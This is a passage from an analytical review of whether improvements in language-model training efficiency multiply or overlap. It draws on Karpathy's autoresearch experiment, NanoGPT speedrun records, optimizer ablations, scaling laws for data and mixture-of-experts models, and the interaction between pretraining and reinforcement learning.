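Long lists of improvements that developers have successfully combined provide a different kind of evidence. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that an AI agent produced in March 2026. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, set up a system he called autoresearch, in which a coding agent experimented for two days with the training code of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20.

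The model belonged to nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models. The agent worked on a 12-layer version. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* explains that whenever a change lowered the loss, the agent saved it and tested the next change on the improved code. Karpathy then applied all the saved changes to a 24-layer model. The measure was how long a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, on a collection of 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which Karpathy writes, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, and the changes "easily translated" to the larger model. Most of the saving came from training on about 8% fewer tokens per parameter.

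gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a summary of the experiment, describes the improvements as additive and compares them to discount coupons that all work together. The result is good evidence that many small improvements can be combined, but it cannot distinguish adding from multiplying. The total gain is 1.12x, or about 0.6% for each of the 20 changes. Twenty gains of that size come to 12% if they multiply and 11.5% if they add. Nor does the total show whether the changes overlap. To find out, Karpathy would have to test each of the 20 on the original code and compare the product with 1.12x.

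The agent's procedure would produce a list of compatible improvements even if most good ideas overlapped. In the opening example, five ways of avoiding duplicate text each give 2x alone but only 2x together. An agent that tried them in turn would keep the first and reject the other four because they no longer helped, and its list would show no sign of the overlap. The roughly 680 changes that Karpathy's agent rejected may include many that would have worked well on the original code. The procedure can also miss reinforcement, because an agent that tries changes one at a time will reject two that help only in combination.

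Choosing the best of 700 trials also favours lucky results, because training runs vary by chance. When Karpathy ran one nanochat configuration seven times, its test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell below the target of 0.2565. The agent selected changes by loss, which is less noisy, but a few of the 20 may still do nothing. Karpathy also trained the larger model five times with all the changes, and the average score was 0.269, well above the target, so the joint gain is real.

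In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the shared code of a public competition. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that this reduced the training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Some of the gain came from changes to the architecture, including a "smear gate", which mixes a little of the previous token into each token. Together, the two rounds made training 1.22x as fast.

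### The NanoGPT speedrun

The competition that developed this code, the NanoGPT speedrun, has a much longer list of improvements. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. By June, according to Wang (2026), automated research by the group Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, for a total factor of about 35.

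These records show the difference between adding and multiplying. The June improvement saved 2.36 seconds, which is 3% of the previous record but less than 0.1% of the original 45 minutes. If each improvement saved a fixed percentage of the original time, the total savings would have exceeded 45 minutes long ago. On average, each record was about 4.6% faster than the one before, even after dozens of others. This doesn't show that the improvements are independent, because each one made the list only by beating a version that already contained the earlier ones.

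METR breaks down the speedup by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x, and new inventions 1.6x. These figures multiply to about the total, as ratios between successive records always do. They also depend on the order in which the ideas were introduced. Contestants first caught up with published research and invented more later, so the inventions had to improve on an already fast model.

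Later records have replaced several earlier improvements. Record 12 made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a software tool for computing attention efficiently. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by one of the contestants, reports that replacing it with FlashAttention 3 saved about 3 more seconds. Contestants also replaced a calculation inside the optimizer with a more accurate one, saving about 1 second, and changed how the strength of existing skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, is set. Another contestant removed the model's first feed-forward layer, after a test showed that it mattered least, and added some training steps to compensate.

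The history therefore includes gains for both FlexAttention and its replacement, although a model uses only one of them at a time. Multiplying the two gains correctly describes the progress across successive records. But if each tool had been added separately to the original code, their gains would have overlapped heavily, because both do the same job. Applying every gain on the list to another model as a separate multiplier would count part of this gain twice.

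Other improvements exist only because of earlier ones. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out its updates so that no direction dominates. It was later used to train larger models such as Kimi K2. Muon multiplies matrices by their own transposes, which gives a symmetric result. A contestant saved about 1 second by calculating only half of that result and copying the rest, a change that would have nothing to speed up with a different optimizer. Rearranging the parameters so that Muon's work divides evenly among the eight chips saved another 1.5 seconds. Earlier choices can also rule out later ones. Contestants wanted to let the model switch off parts of its attention, but many of the published methods were too slow or incompatible with FlashAttention 3, so they designed a new gate.

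A record-setting version can contain code that no longer works. METR reports that an AI agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a fault human contestants had overlooked for months. Removing components one at a time from the latest version would reveal such faults, but the record history only compares whole versions.

The improvements seem to transfer together to larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, notes that contestants in a parallel competition for a model of about 350 million parameters made most of their progress in essentially one step, by applying the methods from the smaller model. The gains also look similar, though slightly smaller, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the speedup comes from using fewer operations, and faster execution accounts for only about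 1.1x, so the result is close to a true compute-equivalent gain.

The same analysis compares the speedrun with the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. At the speedrun's average rate of progress, efficiency would have improved 6.77x between 2019 and 2023, whereas the experiments imply 2.85x. The author suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that the speedrun includes tricks that help only on this benchmark. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires gains to multiply. Speedrun contestants can also keep searching until they find a change that works with everything already in the code, while Gundlach and colleagues had to test four historical changes as they were.

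This search takes considerable effort. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents carry out about 10,000 experimental runs on a version of the speedrun that fixes the model, data and architecture. It found that the agents were very good at tuning and combining existing methods but poor at coming up with new ideas, and that they needed new human records to keep improving. In this case, finding a compatible combination was itself a research task, which a forecast that simply multiplies published gains does not account for.

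### Crossing optimizers, architectures and data

*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests two refinements of Muon separately and together, which lists of records do not do. It compares models trained with neither refinement, with each alone, and with both. One refinement adjusts the size of each update to the shape of the parameter matrix. The other moves Nesterov momentum, a correction that looks slightly ahead along the current direction of change, to a later point in the calculation. The table gives the models' perplexity (lower is better).

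| Model | Neither | Update scaling | Later Nesterov step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 350M | 16.60 | 16.52 | 16.57 | 16.51 |
| Transformer, 1B | 13.72 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.58 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 24.26 | 24.02 | 24.12 | 24.12 |

In the smaller transformer, the refinements lower perplexity by 0.08 and 0.03 separately, a sum of 0.11, and by 0.09 together. In the larger one, they lower it by 0.08 each, a sum of 0.16, and by 0.14 together. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains partly stack. However, rounding alone could produce the shortfall of 0.02 in both cases, because each shortfall is calculated from four figures that may each be off by as much as 0.005. The two gains could therefore be fully additive on the transformers. For changes this small, adding reductions in perplexity is almost equivalent to multiplying compute gains.

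The third model, Gated DeltaNet, replaces standard attention with a form that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. In this model, update scaling alone lowers perplexity by 0.24 and the Nesterov step alone lowers it by 0.14, but together they lower it by only 0.14, so adding the Nesterov step to a model that already has update scaling makes it worse. The combined gain is 0.24 less than the sum of the separate gains, a gap far too large for rounding to explain. Two changes that seem independent in one setting can therefore clearly interfere in another.

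Li and colleagues attribute the interference to the architecture, but their comparison also changes the data and the passage length. They trained the transformers on short passages from the web collection C4, and Gated DeltaNet on passages of about 32,000 tokens from another collection, FineWeb-Edu. Training a standard transformer on the FineWeb-Edu passages, with the same four versions of Muon, would show whether the architecture is responsible.

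Text length affects how well some optimizers perform. APOLLO, which saves memory by compressing its record of past gradients, was the best of those tested on passages of 256 tokens and the worst on passages of about 32,000. Its perplexity rose by 21.87, about three times as much as AdamW's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the compressed record's fixed size, which makes it lose more information as the gradients become more complex. They trained the short and long runs on different numbers of tokens, so the figures show the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

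The study also contains a clear case of two changes reinforcing each other. AdamW adjusts each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. Removing this average when training a 350-million-parameter model raised perplexity from 17.78 to 70.74. When Li and colleagues then added Muon's method of evening out the updates, perplexity fell to 16.86, better than AdamW. A search that tests one change at a time would have rejected the removal. The order of operations also matters. Muon normally accumulates momentum from the raw gradients and then evens out the result. Reversing these steps raised perplexity from 16.60 to 23.01.

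Li and colleagues propose that optimizer changes tend to combine well when they act at different stages of the update and tend to conflict when they compete for the same stage. For example, storing the optimizer's records with fewer bits combines well with restricting updates to a smaller set of directions, because the two methods alter different things. Restricting the directions and evening them out, as Muon does, both alter the direction of the update, so the result depends on which comes first. The rule is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but combinations still have to be tested. The two Muon refinements occupy the same stages in Gated DeltaNet as in a transformer, yet their gains add up only in the transformer.

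The gain from an improvement may also depend on the training data, though the evidence for this is thinner. Karpathy tried several times to replace nanochat's training text with other collections, including FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo, and each attempt made the model worse. Switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix then improved it immediately. With ClimbMix and a smaller model, the training time fell from about 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a larger gain than both rounds of autoresearch combined. The failed collections may have been worse, or they may have needed different settings from those Karpathy had tuned on the original text. He had already found that the best batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) differed with model size, from about 500,000 tokens for 12 layers to about a million for 26. The agent's 20 changes came after the switch to ClimbMix, and the leaderboard includes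 no run that combines them with the earlier text, so their 1.12x gain could be larger or smaller with other data.

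## Pretraining gains that change with the amount of compute

Most of the tests described so far used very small models, while forecasters apply the results to training runs that use millions of times more compute. This works only if the gains stay the same size as compute grows. Some do, but others grow or shrink. Multiplying a gain measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP by one measured at 10²² FLOP may therefore not give the true combined gain at either level.

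### Lines with different slopes

Suppose the old and new methods both follow power laws, with R for the removable loss:

old method: R = K₀ · C^(−s₀)

new method: R = K₁ · C^(−s₁)

Solving each equation for C and dividing the old method's compute by the new method's gives

gain = (K₀/R)^(1/s₀) / (K₁/R)^(1/s₁) = constant · R^(1/s₁ − 1/s₀)

If the two exponents are equal, R cancels and the gain is the same at every loss. If the new method has the larger exponent, R is raised to a negative power, so the gain rises as the loss falls.

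Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs, so each 10% cut in removable loss makes the transformer's gain about 1.55 times as large. The gain is 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4, which a transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77x.

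The 29x figure already involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the fitted LSTM line does not reach a loss of 4.4 until nearly 10¹⁸. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size, but they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

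They treat the gain from the post-2017 transformer refinements they tested in combination as independent of scale. The older design's exponent is 0.089, and its small difference from the modern design's exponent would roughly double that gain when extrapolated over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

A gain can also change with scale without any change to the network. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for dividing a training budget between parameters and data. It put most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Researchers later traced the error in the 2020 formula to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the numbers that represent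 each token), and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error by assuming that the 2022 scaling law is correct. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their level for 2023, the 2020 formula gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The 2022 law gives about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The better division reaches the same loss as the older one with 3.7 times less compute. Their equation gives these gains at other budgets:

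| Compute under the 2020 formula | Gain from the 2022 division |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5x |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3x |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46x |

The two recommendations are nearly the same around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge above that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that this is partly why the mistake lasted until 2022, because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 formula, which is uncertain for many models.

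Multiplying gains measured at different scales can give the wrong combined gain, as these two cases show. The transformer's gain is 7.9x near 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the gain from the new division is 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their product, 29x, is not the combined gain at either compute level. At the larger budget, the transformer's gain alone is in the hundreds.

### The itemized total and the measured total

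Scale dependence may explain why the known innovations come to less than 100x at small scale, far below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues, who take the 22,000x to cover 2012 to 2023, extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352x |
| 2020 to 2022 division | 3.7x |
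| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6x |
| All together | 3,360x |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, but they are not fully independent. The experiments compared LSTMs with well-balanced transformers, which gives a combined gain of about 1,309x at this budget, and the team then divided that gain between the two changes. An error in the 3.7x would therefore change the split between the rows but not the total.

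The 1,309x gain also depends on which system is trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need 1,309 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with that amount. If the LSTM were trained with that amount instead, the fitted slopes imply that a transformer could match it with only about 220 times less compute.

The remaining gap between 3,360x and 22,000x is a factor of 6.5, which is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. A gain of 3,360x over 11 years means efficiency doubled about every 11 months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 8.4 months, but their 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

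The itemized total is very sensitive to the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25% in each direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the slope without fixing any measured point, the total ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. The second test is too pessimistic because it allows lines that miss the measured losses, but even the first gives totals far below 22,000x and well above it. Epoch AI and Forethought both quote a total above 20,000x from an earlier version of the paper, so the close match with Ho and colleagues that some commentary reports is out of date.

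Epoch AI's main objection is that the experiments end about five orders of magnitude below the compute levels they are meant to explain. The slope relating gains to compute could hold up to 10¹⁷ FLOP but flatten or steepen by 10²². The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested, but the 3,360x figure is better treated as a scenario than as a measurement.

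### Selection bias in the measured total

The 22,000x figure has a different weakness. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that Ho and colleagues assume all developers in a given year have equally efficient software. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and they take this into account when choosing their budgets.

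Suppose a company with better methods uses only a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its rivals, while a rival with worse methods uses a huge one. Large datasets then go with poor methods in the records, so extra data appears to help less than it does. As a result, the statistical fit attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. The model calculates the rate of progress in data efficiency by dividing the yearly improvement by β, the exponent on data, so a β that is too low makes progress look too fast.

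Whitfill notes that controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, this suggests that Ho and colleagues overstate the yearly growth rate ninefold. Dividing the growth rate behind the whole 22,000x gain by nine would leave a total of only about 3x, less than the transformer alone gained in tiny models. Other differences must therefore explain much of the discrepancy in β. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

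The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since companies with the most data may also have the best methods. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and −0.5 produced 93%. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Epoch AI's post, whose author also led the 2024 study, accepts the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Experiments avoid this bias because researchers choose how much compute each method gets, but so far they have been possible only at small scale.

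### The choice of reference system

When a technique's gain grows with compute, using the same technique at larger scale can look like continuing progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes hypothetical developers who adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only make their models larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual measurement shows a further 10x of software progress, although the developers' software has not changed.

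Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. They consider mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever-larger compute budgets. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. The efficiency of these transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers, a gain the team assumes is constant.

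Both answers are correct. The first describes how much compute someone still using LSTMs would need, and the second describes how much a present-day developer has gained over the previous design. But a forecaster who multiplies the 63% from the first comparison by the growth in compute is making a mistake, because part of that 63% exists only because compute grew and would not continue if compute stopped growing.

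### Mixture-of-experts models and optimizers

The assumed constant 2x saving from mixture-of-experts models is probably too low for recent designs. The saving is measured against a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Estimates of it have changed a lot as researchers learned how to train the experts, the small networks that each process some of the tokens.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) compared 168 models, all trained on the same 130 billion tokens, and found that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrank as models grew. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) varied the amount of data, used smaller experts, and found that the benefit grew. Its fitted formulas help explain the difference. With D training tokens, the part of the loss that more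 data can remove falls as D^(−0.147) for mixture-of-experts models and as D^(−0.127) for dense ones. Mixture-of-experts models therefore gain more from extra data, which a test with a fixed dataset can't measure.

Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match a well-designed mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. They expect the factor to exceed 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, though their largest model had only 3.7 billion parameters in total.

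Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, give a lower figure with stronger support. They trained more than 300 models at the AI developer Ant Group and found that the gain rises with compute as a power law, and also when a smaller share of the experts handles each token. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The first performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This tested the extrapolation at more than ten times the compute of the largest run behind it, a check that the transformer-LSTM comparison lacks.

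Gundlach and colleagues left it to later work to study properly how this gain scales with compute. Replacing their 2x with 7x would raise their total from 3,360x to about 11,800x, nearly closing the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate. But that gap concerns models up to 2023, and most developers adopted the fine-grained designs later, so the 7x figure matters more for estimates of progress since 2023.

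The gain from a new optimizer may shrink or grow with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the best alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, gave a 1.4x speedup at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the gain from an optimizer called ADANA grows with scale, to about 1.4x over AdamW. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) finds that the gain from enlarging a trained model, instead of training each larger one from scratch, also grows. A short test on small models can't show which pattern a new method will follow, so a developer who selects methods by such tests will tend to keep some whose gains fade and reject some that would have helped at larger scale.

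### Data filtering and the remaining gap

The gain from filtering out poor text is among the most likely to shrink as compute grows. A strict filter helps when a developer has only enough compute to train on part of the available text. With more compute, the developer runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed this for models that match images with text. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget, but looser filters worked better as the budget grew twentyfold.

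Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether language models trained with enough compute do best on unfiltered text. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, in some cases for many passes over the text. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model of 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking most of them.

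Larger models even learned from documents with their words in random order. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents, the 330-million-parameter model ended up better in most cases than with the original sample alone. They suggest that a shuffled document still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris", and that a large enough model can use this without being disrupted by the random order.

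For the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, they predict that leaving the data unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the compute of the largest current training runs. They base this prediction on samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering therefore still helps today's developers, but the gain measured on a small model probably overstates the gain for a large one.

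This complicates the argument that better data explains most of the progress that architecture and training innovations do not. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. Its post notes that if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, although the two models' designs are not that different. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and synthetic text, and spend billions of dollars on data.

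Some of the largest data gains come from distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it shouldn't be multiplied by gains that include all training compute. Epoch AI notes that some studies find very fast progress even after attempts to exclude distilled models.

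*Pretraining progress is mostly data* provides the most direct measurement. Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0x gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7x gain. They conclude that the two are mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

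Their compute figures suggest otherwise. The separate gains multiply to 44x, but the joint gain was about 15x over six years (1.57x a year). If both separate gains start from the 2019 system, data and model improvements overlap considerably. The agreement in benchmark points doesn't rule this out, since points and compute multipliers are different units, and the points come from a single run of each combination.

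Better data could still account for much of the missing 6.5x. Gundlach and colleagues left out of their 3,360x a gain of up to 3x from better datasets and 1.68x from tokenizers, because they considered both figures highly uncertain. Together these would supply up to about 5x. The 3x comes from comparisons at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, so it is more relevant to large models than the 12x that Patel and Han measured. The 12x is also a gain on benchmarks, while Ho and colleagues measured loss. Text that helps a model answer school-style questions need not lower its loss on other text by as much. Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

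## Post-training on top of better pretraining

Forecasters who multiply the gains from pretraining and post-training assume that if a post-training method improves an old base model as much as 10x the pretraining compute would, it will do the same for a newer, better one. The gain could be smaller, because the new model already does some of what the method teaches, or larger, because some methods only work on a model that is already fairly capable.

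### How the base model changes the gain

Post-training works partly by drawing out ability that the base model already has. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, post-training can make it answer correctly most of the time. If better pretraining has already raised the success rate to nine in ten, the same post-training can add little, so the two gains overlap.

Reinforcement learning can work the other way, because it needs some successes to reward. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and a checker gives every attempt a reward. The update depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

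advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results |
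|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A better base model that raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% gives reinforcement learning almost ten times as many groups to learn from. A rise from 90% to 99% on an easier problem leaves it with far fewer. The same improvement in pretraining can therefore make post-training more valuable on some problems and less valuable on others.

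Developers also move material from post-training into pretraining. When they add worked solutions and question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining text, the base model learns from them what it used to learn in fine-tuning. This substitution shrinks the post-training gain, so multiplying the old post-training gain by the new pretraining gain counts the same improvement twice. One study converted raw text into short question-and-answer pairs for pretraining, and the resulting models were still better after instruction tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that the study did not check whether the advantage survives reasoning-heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

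### Estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from post-training from published results, without running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with some enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's was a lower bound on the gain. For example, Google fine-tuned its PaLM model on carefully cleaned scientific papers to make Minerva. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two hard mathematics and science tests, a gain of more than 67x. On two easier tests, the gain was about 5x.

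Where Davidson and colleagues found no such pair, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one case, using 200 times as much pretraining compute raised a score by 20 percentage points, and a new way of giving feedback raised it by 8. They calculated that the feedback was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining compute. Overall, they estimated that the typical gain on relevant benchmarks was equivalent to a 5x to 30x increase in pretraining compute. Achieving it took a one-time use of less than 10% of pretraining compute, and often less than 0.1%.

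AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, offers some evidence of how such enhancements combine. Its developers made six successive changes to how they fine-tuned the model and chose among its answers. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, which Davidson and colleagues estimate is equivalent to a more than 6x increase in compute. Three of the six changes slightly lowered the score when added, but the order may explain this, since each change was added on top of the earlier ones.

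Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, turned such figures into a trend. They sorted the enhancements into five categories and guessed how far each new method added to earlier ones in its category. To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total = C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴)

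If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6. Their category totals for late 2023 are 169x for fine-tuning data, 161x for ways of choosing among answers, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolds and 16x for tools. Multiplied in full, these come to about 860 million. The table gives the totals for other values of M, with the yearly growth they report for each.

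| M | Total by late 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200x | 4x |
| 0.45 | 5,700x | 6x |
| 0.6 | 45,000x | 10x |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million x | 40x |

The forecast depends almost entirely on M, which Lifland and colleagues estimated by judgement. Their main evidence was a single pair of scaffolds whose gains multiplied in full on one benchmark, where they had expected heavy overlap. They wrote the forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, and its published summary describes the estimates as very rough and calls for experiments on combinations of improvements.

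The formula also has no term for the base model, although the same document contains two signs that it matters. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9x on many tests with PaLM, but nearer 1.5x on several tasks with later models. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easy to beat.

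### Reinforcement learning from weak and strong starting points

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because varying both pretraining and post-training is very expensive with ordinary language models. They pretrained models to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on examples that list possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on chess puzzles, rewarding only complete, correct solutions. They did this with 36 pretrained models, with four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters and a range of pretraining lengths.

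Their fitted law for pass@1, the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt, is

pass@1 = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f rises as pretraining loss falls. The function g is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grows with T, whereas it would be constant if pretraining and reinforcement learning were independent on the pass@1 scale. In fits that left out one model size at a time, a tenfold increase in T raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Increasing N also raised g, but by less.

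Some of this may be because pass@1 follows an S-shaped curve, on which a weak model near the bottom gains few points even from useful training. The larger models were already near the top on the easiest puzzles, and reinforcement learning added little there. Shen and colleagues therefore base their law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

Their estimates of where reinforcement learning would level off are harder to explain away. They could make these estimates only for the 20-million-parameter model, the one size they trained for long enough. Across ten starting points, the estimated final level ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If those estimates are right, no amount of extra reinforcement learning would bring the worst of these models up to the best.

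The best split of a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning suggests a milder interaction. If performance depended on the product of pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute, each raised to a fixed power, efficiency gains in the two stages would multiply exactly, and the best share for reinforcement learning would be the same at every scale. In the fitted law, that share rises from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% where the 680-million-parameter model does. Multiplying the gains is a tolerable approximation within that range. It is less safe at larger budgets, because predictions for the largest model, made from the smaller ones alone, had about three times the error of the other predictions.

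Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They compared 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Longer pretraining made the model improve faster during reinforcement learning and score higher afterward.

Very little pretraining on a topic may be enough to make reinforcement learning work. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems told as stories. They varied how often the pretraining text included very simple problems in a second kind of story. When these made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second kind. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with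 20 steps. Near such a threshold, a small change in the pretraining data can decide whether reinforcement learning helps, so no constant multiplier can describe its benefit.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones reliable. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already produce correct answers given 128 or 1,024 attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent but does not extend the range of problems the model can solve.

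*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this for the standard method because, as the table of mixed groups shows, a problem with no correct attempt provides nothing to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum, an ordered set of training problems, and argues that this can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

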